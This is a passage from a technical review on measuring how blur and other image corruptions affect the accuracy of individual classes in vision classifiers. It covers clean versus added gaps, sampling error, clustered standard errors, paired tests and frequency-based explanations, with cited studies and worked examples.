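SigLIP 2 lost the least under the strongest blur, but its input images are 384 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the other models. A 4-pixel blur is about 1.0% of the image width for SigLIP 2 and 1.8% for the others, so part of its apparent stability may come from the milder blur.

Pathology has a similar gap in its evidence. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 16 cell types in patches 40 pixels wide, with up to about 820 validation images per type. Their best network, a small vision transformer, had a macro-F1 of 0.917 on sharp patches. When they blurred the resized patches, its macro-F1 fell to 0.913 at σ = 0.4, 0.843 at σ = 0.8 and 0.598 at σ = 1.6, which is a strong blur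 at 4% of the patch width.

Kagiyama and colleagues also plotted confusion matrices. Their ResNet recognised adenocarcinoma and smooth muscle cells well but often confused neutrophils, plasma cells and stromal cells with other types. They don't say the matrices come from blurred patches, though, so it's unclear whether blur mostly harms the types that were already difficult.

Other applied work also combines the classes in one score. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses balanced accuracy and macro-F1 as its main measures. These stop common lesion types from dominating the result, but they can still hide which type fails. *Look at What Matters* (2026) grades diabetic eye disease and reports changes under blur in a single agreement score, which penalises a wrong grade more the further it is from the right one. Blur lowers the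 score by 0.053 from 0.648 with ordinary training, and by 0.004 from 0.704 with the paper's own method. The score doesn't show whether blur makes the model miss severe cases, which a hospital would also want to know.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests traffic-sign classifiers on a change in brightness between night and day, using the ten largest classes of a German benchmark. It reports accuracy only for the ten classes combined, which is about 50% for ordinary classifiers.

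A per-class table would be especially useful in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases. Its classifier is 99.57% accurate on clean images and stays above 90% under Gaussian blur up to severity 4 of 5, but falls to 64.06% at severity 5. With so few clean errors, a disease that made up 5% of the test images could have a clean error rate of at most 8.6%. Any much larger gap between classes of that size at severity 5 would therefore come almost entirely from the blur.

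### Clean gap and added gap

A statement such as "cats are 30 points less accurate than dogs under blur" mixes an older difference with a newer one. For two classes $i$ and $j$, the clean gap is the difference between their clean accuracies, and the gap under corruption is the same difference on corrupted images. The part that the corruption added is

$$\text{added gap}=\text{gap under corruption}-\text{clean gap}=\mathrm{drop}_j-\mathrm{drop}_i$$

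where $i$ is the class with the higher clean accuracy. In the invented example of cats and dogs used earlier, dogs fell from 93% to 90% and cats from 85% to 30%. The clean gap is 8 points, the gap under blur is 60, and blur added 52, which is also the difference between the two drops (55 − 3).

*FairSAM* (2025) separately scores how much demographic groups differ in accuracy on corrupted images and how much they differ in performance degradation. The same two scores would work for classes.

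With several classes, we can compare each one with the mean rather than with another class. Benz and colleagues published enough figures to do this for a ResNet56 that they trained to resist attacks, although their altered images are adversarial rather than naturally corrupted. Cat was usually the weakest class, and the shortfalls from the mean are approximate.

| Training | Mean, clean | Weakest class below mean, clean | Mean, attacked | Weakest class below mean, attacked | Added by the attack |
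|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 78.9% | about 30 points | 48.8% | just over 30 points | close to 0 |
| With extra weight on weak classes | 75.0% | about 10 points | 40.2% | about 15 points | about 5 points |

In the first row, nearly all of the shortfall under attack was already there on clean images, so it isn't evidence that the attack affects cats especially badly. The attack lowered the weakest class's accuracy by about as many points as the average class's. In the second row, the shortfall under attack is only half as large, but the attack added more to it. The second model's accuracy under attack is therefore more even across classes, even though its losses from the attack are less even.

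Benz and colleagues don't give the per-class figures needed to do the same calculation for defocus blur or frost. They do give the clean-image figures for a normally trained ResNet56, which scores 83.7% on cats, 9.2 points below its overall accuracy of 92.9%.

The subtraction must use the same class's shortfall on clean and corrupted images. Suppose accuracy on clean images is 9 points below the mean for cats and 5 below for dogs, while under frost it is 12 below for cats and 20 below for dogs. Subtracting the worst clean shortfall from the worst frost shortfall gives 11 points, but frost added 3 points for cats and 15 for dogs. This could easily happen with real data, since the weakest class changed from cat to dog in the CIFAR-10-C results.

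The added gap can also be negative. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 20% on one class and from 50% to 15% on another. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 5, so the added gap is −40 points, even though the model now misclassifies most images in both classes.

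## When is a measured gap between classes real?

Every gap described so far is a difference between measured accuracies, and a measured accuracy depends partly on which photographs happened to be in the test set. Suppose a model would correctly label half of all possible photographs of some class. On a random sample of 50 it might get 25 right, but 21 or 30 would not be surprising. The standard error is the typical size of this chance deviation:

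$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the true accuracy and $n$ the number of images. With $p=0.5$ and ImageNet's 50 images per class, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, or 14 points either way, so a class measured at 50% could easily have a true accuracy of 40% or 60%. CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 images per class, which cuts the standard error to 1.6 points and the 95% interval to about 3 points either way.

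The gap between two classes' accuracies is less certain than either accuracy, because both contain sampling error. Near 50% accuracy, two classes have to differ by about 20 points on ImageNet, or about 4 on CIFAR-10, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The formula fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative. In the study by Cui and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified 50 of 50 ostrich images correctly and 8 of 50 screen images. The Wilson intervals for these scores are 93% to 100% and 8% to 29%, so the gap isn't due to sampling error alone.

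### The best and worst of 1,000 classes

If a model had a true accuracy of exactly 70% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 6.5 points. The chance deviations roughly follow a bell curve, and the most extreme of 1,000 draws from a bell curve typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. Since 3.2 × 6.5 is about 21, the measured accuracies would run from roughly 50% to 90%. Exact binomial probabilities give a similar range, with about two classes scoring 50% or lower and two or three scoring 88% or higher. A table of the best and worst classes would then show a gap of about 40 points, even though the true accuracies are equal.

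If all ten CIFAR-10 classes had a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of each measured accuracy would be 1.4 points. The highest and lowest scores would typically lie 1.5 standard errors from 70%, so the measured accuracies would range from about 68% to 72%.

Chance can also make blur seem to hurt some classes more than others. At a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy of a class with 50 images has a standard error of 3.1 points. If blur lowered every class's true accuracy to 50%, the standard error would rise to 7.1 points, and the measured spread across classes would more than double.

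(These errors come only from the choice of test photographs. Retraining the model with another seed changes its class accuracies too.)

### 3,750 files, 50 photographs

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, so the 3,750 test files for each class show only 50 scenes. The copies are not independent: if a fence hides half of an ostrich in the original, it does so in every copy. Treating them as independent would wrongly lower the standard error at 50% accuracy from 7.1 percentage points to 0.8.

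*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may be about one passage of text. It recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation between results from the same source. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between a model's results on two copies of one photograph, the 3,750 files are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{50\times 75}{1+74\rho}$$

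independent photographs. That is 3,750 if $\rho=0$ and 50 if $\rho=1$. If $\rho=0.3$, it is about 160, and even an unlimited number of copies couldn't raise it above 167.

One can compute the standard error without estimating $\rho$ by averaging each photograph's 75 results into one score and dividing the standard deviation of the 50 scores by $\sqrt{50}$.

Published confidence intervals sometimes ignore clustering. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on ORBIT, a collection of phone videos that blind and low-vision people took of their belongings. In videos that show a single object, accuracy was 41.8% for objects that assist blind people, such as Braille devices, and 58.9% for other objects. The paper gives both figures a 95% interval of ±0.1 points. Treating 27,500 frames,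 each labelled by 25 models, as 687,500 independent tests would produce an interval of about that width. But the frames show only 55 assistive objects. If accuracy varied between objects with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval for the assistive objects would be about ±8 points. There would probably still be a gap, but its size would be much less certain than the published intervals imply.

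### Removing chance from the spread

Sampling error nearly always makes classes look more unequal than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the range and the variance. All six came out too high on average. For the variance, the excess has a simple form:

$$\text{expected observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance}$$

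So the correction takes three steps:

1. Compute the variance of the measured class accuracies.
2. For each class, compute $a_k(1-a_k)/n_k$, where $a_k$ is its measured accuracy and $n_k$ its number of images, and average the results.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. If the answer is negative, report zero.

Here are two invented models with a mean accuracy of 70% and 50 images per class. The variances are in squared percentage points.

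| Observed standard deviation | Observed variance | Sampling variance | Corrected variance | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 400 | 34 | 366 | 19.1 points |
| 8 points | 64 | 41 | 23 | 4.8 points |

The correction barely changes the spread when classes differ a lot, but it removes nearly half of the smaller spread. With 1,000 images per class, it would change the 20-point figure by less than 0.1 points.

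The usual way to put an interval around the corrected figure is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing images with replacement and recomputes the result. Each resample adds more sampling error, so the intervals can miss the true value. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained zero, even with the correction above. When they subtracted roughly twice the sampling variance in each resample, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

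### Measuring the worst classes again

The corrected variance estimates how much classes differ, but it doesn't identify the weak ones. Classes at the bottom of a ranking are there partly through bad luck, so their measured accuracy is too low on average. Choosing the worst classes using one half of the photographs and measuring their accuracy on the other half avoids this bias.

Suppose again that all 1,000 classes have a true accuracy of 70%. The ten classes that score worst on the first 25 photographs of each class would average about 45% on those photographs, but about 70% on the other 25. Classes that really are weak would stay low on the other 25. One can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that both halves are used to measure accuracy.

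All 75 copies of a photograph must stay in the same half, or that photograph's quirks will affect the results in both halves. Splitting also leaves only 25 photographs per class in each half, which gives a single class a standard error of 10 points at 50% accuracy. Splitting therefore works better for a group, such as the worst 100 classes, than for one class.

### Comparing two models on one class

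Suppose model A correctly labels 35 of a class's 50 blurred photographs (70%) and model B labels 27 (54%). If they had seen different photographs, the gap of 16 points would have a standard error of 9.6, and it could easily be chance. But they saw the same photographs, so we can also count where they disagreed. Here are two ways to get the same accuracies:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 26 | 18 |
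| Only A right | 9 | 17 |
| Only B right | 1 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.0 points | 10.0 points |
| McNemar p-value | 0.02 | 0.17 |

McNemar's test uses only the photographs on which exactly one model is right. If the models are equally good, each of these is a coin toss. In case 1 there are ten tosses, and A wins nine. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

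$$2\times\frac{10+1}{2^{10}}\approx 0.02$$

In case 2, a 17–9 split is much less surprising. The standard errors in the table come from the paired formula in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which divides the standard deviation of the per-item score differences between two models by $\sqrt{n}$.

An error bar around each model's accuracy would look the same in both cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) warns that one error bar per model is not, in general, enough to judge every comparison on a leaderboard. The same test can also compare a single model's accuracy on sharp and blurred versions of one class.

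### Correcting for 1,000 tests

The 9–1 split is fairly good evidence if the researcher chose the class in advance. But someone who tests all 1,000 classes at the 5% level could find up to about 50 "significant" differences between two equally good models.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-C needs a p-value below 0.00005. With 50 photographs per class, McNemar's test can't reach that unless one model gets at least 16 more of them right than the other, a gap of 32 percentage points. Most real differences in ImageNet-C would fail this test. CIFAR-10-C has only ten classes, so its threshold is 0.005.

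The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but aims to keep their expected share of the reported classes below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 1,000, and reports that class and all classes before it. If 100 classes have p-values of 0.005 or less, all 100 are reported. A class with a 9–1 split would be reported only if at least 430 classes had p-values as low as its own.

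### Labels that no model can match

A gap that isn't due to chance may still come from wrong labels rather than the model, since they lower a class's accuracy for every model. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that more than 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. That is about three photographs per class on average, but probably more for similar-looking animals, which even trained people find hard to tell apart.

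Wrong labels can make a class look less accurate but slightly more robust than it is. If 10% of a class's labels are wrong and the model never predicts those labels, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% under corruption will be measured as a fall from 81% to 45%, or 36 points instead of 40.

Some labels also overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "tusker" (an animal with tusks) and "African elephant", so a model that answers "tusker" for an African elephant counts as wrong. Photographs with several objects but only one label also cause errors. Peychev and colleagues studied 962 models and found that these missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's errors. Missing labels affected artifacts more than animals and plants.

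When an image has several valid labels, accurate models avoid some of the cases where a valid answer is marked wrong by learning which label ImageNet tends to use. Blur could remove the cues they rely on, so an elephant class might lose accuracy even though the model still recognises an elephant. To check, one can accept every valid label on both the sharp and the blurred images and see whether the drop remains.

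### Can anyone still recognise the object?

Severe corruption can remove the information needed to name an object. If a class's accuracy falls to 5% because its photographs have become unrecognisable, the drop doesn't reflect a flaw in the model. To check for this, researchers can measure people's accuracy on the same images for each class.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory study of how well people classify pictures with six artificial distortions, such as covering the picture with small stickers or redrawing it in vertical lines. The benchmark has 16 broad classes with 273 images each. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose a class. Their average accuracy was 71.0% on pictures with digital glitches and 29.1% on those with stickers.

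The paper reports human accuracy by distortion but not by class. A breakdown by class would be imprecise because the 11,400 trials are spread over 16 classes, six distortions and five strengths. That leaves about 24 trials per combination, which gives a standard error of 10 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

A model can exceed human accuracy. On the sticker images, the best model scored 53.4% and the best person 35.7%, probably because the model used bits of background between the stickers. If people can recognise the objects in a class, the images must contain enough information to identify them, but a model may still recognise objects that people can't.

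Training a model on the distortion gives another estimate of what is recoverable. When Li and colleagues did this with a large vision transformer, its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the original failures weren't due to missing information. Its accuracy on the strongest mosaic rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%. Repeating the experiment with defocus blur and reporting the results by class would help separate classes the model hasn't learned to recognise from those the blur has probably erased. This would need new training photographs, since training on the test images would spoil the result.

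### The same blur in different doses

If the experimenter blurs each picture by the same number of pixels at each model's own resolution, two models with different input sizes are tested differently. This happened with the wheelchair classifiers of Ahmed and colleagues.

Blurring photographs before resizing them can also create a gap that looks like a difference in robustness between classes. Suppose the experimenter blurs the original photographs by 4 pixels and then shrinks them to a width of 224 pixels. A photograph that was 1,000 pixels wide ends up with a blur of 0.9 pixels, while one that was 400 pixels wide ends up with 2.2. If one class came mostly from large professional photographs and another from small web images, the second class could get more than twice the blur. Blurring after resizing avoids this, as does setting the blur as a share of picture width.

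### Does artificial blur stand in for real blur?

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), tested ten models on ImageNet-C's four blurs and on a set called Real Blurry Images. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Error, artificial blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
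| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that results on artificial blur track results on real blur, because all ten models rank in a similar order on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. But the reductions in error are much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error of ResNet-50 by 20 points on artificial blur and by only 7 on real blur.

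A larger comparison found nearly the same ratio. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a set of 8,900 photographs that blind people took to find out what was in front of them. The dataset covers 200 ImageNet classes, and 2,528 of its photographs are flagged for blur. Across 90 models, each ten-point increase in accuracy on ImageNet-C's blurs corresponded to an increase of only 4.2 points on the real blurred photographs. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that methods for improving robustness have been fitted too closely to artificial corruptions.

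The measured effect of real blur also depends on the dataset. Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of blur from that of other flaws, such as poor lighting. Across their 25 CLIP models, blur lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points on ORBIT but only 1 point on VizWiz-Classification. One possible reason is that Bafghi and Gurari, when building VizWiz-Classification, kept a photograph only if at least two of five people had named one of the chosen objects when describing it. This rule excludes photographs too poor to recognize, but it also removes some of the worst blur.

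These results compare whole models, and a benchmark that ranks models correctly could still rank classes wrongly. VizWiz-Classification is too small to test this for most classes, as half of them have only 4 to 21 photographs, including sharp ones. The sharp and blurred photographs also show different scenes, so a drop in a class's accuracy would reflect both blur and differences in content.

Massiceti and colleagues provide some evidence for groups of objects. In ORBIT, CLIP was 29 points less accurate on objects that only blind people use, such as guide canes, than on everyday objects. Blur generally didn't widen this clean gap. However, accuracy on the objects that only blind people use started lower, so it had less room to fall.

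### What if the model has already seen blur?

ImageNet-C was designed to test corruptions that a model hadn't met in training. Li and colleagues argue that this no longer holds for models trained on huge collections of web images, such as LAION, because these already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They give three kinds of evidence:

- They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures.
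- Modern models score uniformly well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C's new distortions.
- By a standard measure of distance between image collections (the Fréchet inception distance), LAION is closer to ImageNet-C, at about 40, than to LAION-C, at about 70.

The search results are the most direct evidence that web data contains these corruptions. The scores are weaker evidence, because LAION-C may be harder for other reasons. Neither shows how much of a model's robustness comes from having seen images with these corruptions rather than from better general recognition.

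If the argument is right, a high score on ImageNet-C no longer proves that a model can handle corruptions it hasn't seen in training. The web might contain many blurred photographs of cats but few of oscilloscopes, so a web-trained model's accuracy under blur could drop less for cats because it was trained on blurred cats, rather than because it uses features that survive blur. Li and colleagues didn't count corrupted training images by class, so this is only a possibility.

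The gap would still be real, because someone who relies on the model to identify a blurred oscilloscope gets the same wrong answer whatever the training data contained. Web-scale training doesn't make gaps between objects disappear either. Massiceti and colleagues found that captions in three web datasets mentioned assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. Models with more training data were more accurate on both groups, but the gap between the groups stayed roughly constant.

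## Why does blur hurt some classes more than others?

Blur removes fine detail from a photograph and leaves the coarse structure. It should therefore do the most harm to classes that a model recognises by fine detail, and to classes that differ from a similar class only in fine detail. Both ideas have some experimental support, but few experiments test them class by class on whole blurred photographs.

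### What blur removes

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats over a given distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and those that repeat every 20 pixels have a frequency of 0.05. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies, directions and strengths. Fur, feathers and wire mesh consist mainly of high frequencies, while large patches of colour and the rough outline of an object consist mainly of low ones.

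Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a pattern with frequency $f$ by

$$H(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

This gives the following shares of contrast left after blurring:

| Pattern repeats every | σ = 1 pixel | σ = 2 pixels | σ = 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | less than 0.1% |
| 10 pixels | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 20 pixels | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 40 pixels | 99% | 95% | 82% |

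A blur of σ = 2, which made the classifier mistake the Persian cat for a toy poodle, nearly erases a 4-pixel pattern but hardly changes a 20-pixel one. Doubling the blur has the same effect on a pattern as halving its size, because the formula depends only on σ times $f$.

Defocus blur behaves differently at high frequencies, where it can add misleading detail as well as remove real detail. For a uniform disc of radius $R$, contrast falls to zero at a frequency of about $0.61/R$. The benchmark's radius is 3 pixels at severity 1, which removes patterns that repeat about every 5 pixels, and 10 pixels at severity 5, which removes those that repeat about every 16. Slightly finer patterns keep up to 13% of their contrast, but it is reversed, so dark stripes appear where the light ones were.

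The detail lost to motion blur depends on the blur's direction. A uniform smear 10 pixels long completely erases stripes that repeat every 10 pixels and run perpendicular to the motion. ImageNet-C chooses the blur angle at random, so the accuracy for a class with mostly vertical stripes is an average over photographs that lost their stripes and photographs that kept them.

### From lost detail to a wrong label

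Blur changes a label in three steps:

1. It weakens some of the frequencies that the model uses to recognise the class.
2. The representation that reaches the last layer moves.
3. If it moves across the boundary with another class, the model gives the wrong label.

Write $z$ for the representation, $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for the true class, $w_j$ for those of a rival class, and $b_k$ and $b_j$ for the constants that the layer adds to the two scores. The distance from the representation to the boundary between the two classes is

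$$d=\frac{(w_k-w_j)\cdot z+b_k-b_j}{\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert}$$

The label changes to the rival when blur moves the representation towards this boundary by more than $d$. Movement parallel to the boundary has no effect, however large it is. Here are three invented classes:

| Class | Distance to nearest boundary | Movement towards it under blur | Label under blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (nearest rival: malamute) | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
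| Ostrich | 10 | 3 | Right |
| Zebra, recognised only by fine stripes | 10 | 12 | Wrong |

Blur degrades husky and ostrich images equally, but huskies are easier to misclassify because they closely resemble malamutes. Zebras don't closely resemble another class, but the model still misclassifies them because blur removes the features it uses to recognise them. If blur shifts malamutes in the same direction as huskies, malamutes end up further from the boundary between the two classes, and their accuracy may rise.

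Dodge and Karam compared VGG16's responses to the sharp and blurred versions of the Persian cat photograph. The first convolutional layer's responses changed only slightly, but the last convolutional layer's changed a lot. They concluded that small changes in early layers grow as they pass through the network. They showed this for a single photograph, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

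A study of object detectors, which locate and name objects, seems to find the opposite. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) compared features of clean images with features of pixelated ones, which lose fine detail much as blurred images do. The two sets overlapped more in deep layers than in shallow ones, so they concluded that shallow layers are more vulnerable. The two results may be compatible, because Dodge and Karam compared individual responses to one picture in a convolutional network, whereas Pathak and colleagues compared many pictures, mostly in transformers, on two-dimensional maps that don't preserve distances exactly. Neither analysis separates the classes, so we don't know whether fragile classes go wrong earlier in a network than robust ones.

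### Texture, shape and frequency shortcuts

Dodge and Karam suggested that blur may be harmful because networks rely on specific textures. If so, a network that relies less on texture should lose less accuracy from the same loss of detail. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides a test by comparing ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial images, using filtered photographs from Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects. Each network is scored only on images it labelled correctly before filtering.

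| Network | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Adversarial training | 71.1% | 3.6% |

The filtered pictures contained the same information for both networks, so the large difference must come from what each had learned to use. However, in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made more errors on blurred images than an ordinary one, probably because it also made more errors on sharp images. The Caltech-256 scores exclude errors on sharp images.

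These are averages over all classes. To explain a gap between classes, one has to show that the same network uses different frequencies for different classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, did this with ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from a class's images and recorded how much the network's loss (its training error score) rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal did the most harm, and tested the network on what was left of the pictures. If a network still recognises a class from so few frequencies, and also gives that label to other filtered pictures, they call the frequencies a shortcut. These are some of the results for a ResNet18:

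| Class | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, 5% of frequencies | Other classes' filtered images given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Hummingbird | 94% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Airliner | 96% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

When pictures are filtered to keep only the 5% of frequencies that work best for their class, the network can still recognize zebras but not wagons. The result for container ships calls for some caution, because the network also gives that label to nearly a fifth of the filtered pictures from other classes (last column).

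Zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the network appears to recognise zebras almost entirely by their stripes. It classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. When Wang and colleagues tested it on paintings, sketches and toys of horses, which have a zebra's shape without the stripes, it classified only 3% of them as zebras. Blur that removed the stripes might have a similar effect, but Wang and colleagues didn't test blur, and the horse pictures also differed from the training photographs in style.

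A class that depends on texture is vulnerable to blur only if the texture is fine compared with the blur. For example, when a zebra fills the frame and its stripes repeat every 20 pixels, a blur of σ = 2 pixels leaves them 82% of their contrast. The stripes of a distant zebra, repeating every 4 pixels, lose almost all of it.

The shortcuts a classifier learns depend on its training images. Wang and colleagues retrained the ResNet18 on pictures whose original textures had been replaced. When test pictures were filtered to keep only 5% of their frequencies, its accuracy fell from 80% to 6% on zebras and rose from 80% to 98% on Siamese cats. However, it now also labeled 55% of the other filtered pictures as Siamese cats. They describe the zebra shortcut as based on texture and the cat shortcut as based on shape.

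They also made artificial images in which one class contained only a single band of frequencies. Networks learned that class first whether the band was the lowest, the highest or one in between. Networks therefore tend to use whatever patterns separate the classes most easily, whether fine or coarse, and these patterns will differ from class to class.

Classes with shortcuts might be fragile under corruption. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) tested this in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a faster search that keeps about 5% of the frequencies. From those frequencies, ResNet18 could still recognise 22 classes more than half the time, compared with 33 for ResNet50, 54 for a vision transformer and 142 for CCT, a compact transformer.

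These classes were more accurate than the others on ImageNet-C. They generally did worse than the others only on cartoons, paintings and toys, where the usual textures were missing. CCT, which had the most shortcuts, was also much more accurate on ImageNet-C than ResNet50 (57.7% against 48.9%), though their accuracies on clean images were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues explain that most corruptions in ImageNet-C leave texture largely intact, so the shortcuts still work.

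This is weak evidence about blur. The result pools all the corruptions, and blur removes more texture than brightness or fog does. The shortcut classes were also more accurate on clean images, so their higher accuracy under corruption doesn't prove that they lost less accuracy. There may also be a selection effect, because an easy class is more likely to remain recognisable from 5% of its frequencies. To predict how blur affects a class, one would need to know whether its shortcut lies at low or high frequencies, since only a low-frequency shortcut would survive.

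### Small objects and helpful backgrounds

Blur that barely affects a large object can erase a small one. Relative to the object's size, a blur of σ = 2 on a cup 40 pixels wide is as strong as a blur of σ = 10 on a cup 200 pixels wide. A class whose objects usually appear small should therefore lose more accuracy.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Robust Onion*, which tested object detectors on photographs pixelated by shrinking them and enlarging them again. At severity 4, an object 32 pixels wide shrinks to 2 pixels, and one 96 pixels wide shrinks to 6. Pathak and colleagues measured robustness as the score on the pixelated images divided by the score on the clean ones. Detectors were more robust on large objects than on small ones. Across classes, robustness correlated with average object size, at 0.52 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 0.45 on ODinW-13, a group of 13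 smaller datasets.

By contrast, the number of examples of a class had almost no correlation with its robustness (about 0.02 on both). This is evidence against the idea that a class is fragile simply because it is rare.

A correlation of 0.52 means that size accounts for about 27% of the variation between classes, but some of that may be due to the number of objects in the image. The easiest classes on COCO included parking meters, stop signs and toilets, which are large but also tend to appear alone, and detectors did much better on images with only one or two objects. Pathak and colleagues didn't enlarge or shrink the same objects to isolate the effect of size. Their result may also be weaker for classifiers, which don't have to find small objects before identifying them and often get photographs with one object in the middle.

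The background may protect some classes. *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that when only the foreground object was blurred, a classifier that used both object and background did better than one that used only the object. It did so at every blur level, most clearly above σ = 5. The background helped more when the classes came from different groups, such as animals and vehicles, than when they were all animals. Dogs, horses and sheep can all stand in a field, so the field does little to distinguish them. Blur across the whole photograph damages the background too, but the broad colours of sea or grass should survive fairly well.

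### Why a close rival matters

The clearest test of the effect of competing classes uses the same animals in easy and hard comparisons. In *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017), Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues showed people grey pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars for 12.5 milliseconds each. Some pictures contained only low, middle or high spatial frequencies. The low-frequency filter had the same bell shape as Gaussian blur.

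People had to tell animals from cars in one task, birds from cats or dogs in another, and ducks from pigeons in the hardest. Low frequencies were enough to tell a duck from a car, but not to tell it reliably from a cat or a pigeon. Accuracy was highest at low frequencies for animals and cars, but rose with frequency in the other two tasks, most steeply for ducks and pigeons.

Two computer models showed the same pattern. They were simple imitations of the visual system that compared small patches of the pictures, not modern neural networks. Ashtiani and colleagues trained and tested them on the same frequencies, so the models didn't fail because the blur was unfamiliar. For these models, at least, low frequencies carried too little information to tell a duck from a pigeon.

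Neural networks also have trouble with classes that look alike. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) tests a ResNet18 on 30 classes of aircraft. Removing a few high frequencies slightly improved its accuracy, perhaps by reducing noise, but removing many made accuracy collapse. Removing low frequencies with filters of the same sizes caused a much more gradual decline. An aircraft's shape is enough to tell it from a dog, but all 30 classes have roughly the same shape. *Fine-to-coarse Knowledge Transfer For Low-Res Image Classification* (2016) describes car models and bird species as extremely hard to tell apart at low resolution.

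However, the classes that are closest on sharp images may not be the closest on degraded ones. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) uses ResNet-50 features to measure how fine-grained datasets are. As noise increases and resolution falls, a dataset of North American birds becomes more fine-grained than datasets of aircraft, cars and food. Birds may therefore lose more of what distinguishes them than aircraft do, although this comparison is between datasets, not between classes within one dataset.

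The meaning of the labels isn't a reliable guide to the closest rival either. Blur changed the predicted label for the Persian cat to toy poodle, not to one of ImageNet's other domestic cats. A blurred Persian cat may well look more like a small fluffy dog than like a sleek Siamese cat. The confusion matrix for blurred images is therefore a better guide to the closest rival under blur than a label hierarchy.

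### Blurred faces in ImageNet

The most detailed figures on how blur affects individual ImageNet classes come from a privacy study, *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) tested whether the faces in ImageNet could be hidden without making the dataset less useful. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the collection. Few ImageNet classes are about people, but people often appear with the object, for example drinking a beer or walking a dog.

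They blurred the faces and trained 15 kinds of network, three times each, on both the original and the blurred images. They tested each network on the same kind of images it had trained on. Blurring lowered average top-1 accuracy by 0.7 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4, but accuracy changed much more in some classes.

Classes with more blurred area tended to lose more accuracy. The correlation was 0.28 for top-1 accuracy loss and 0.44 for top-5. The top-5 loss rose from 0.3 points in classes where blur covered less than 1% of the image to 4.0 points where it covered at least 8%. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but blurred area accounts for only about 8% of the variation in top-1 losses and 19% in top-5 losses.

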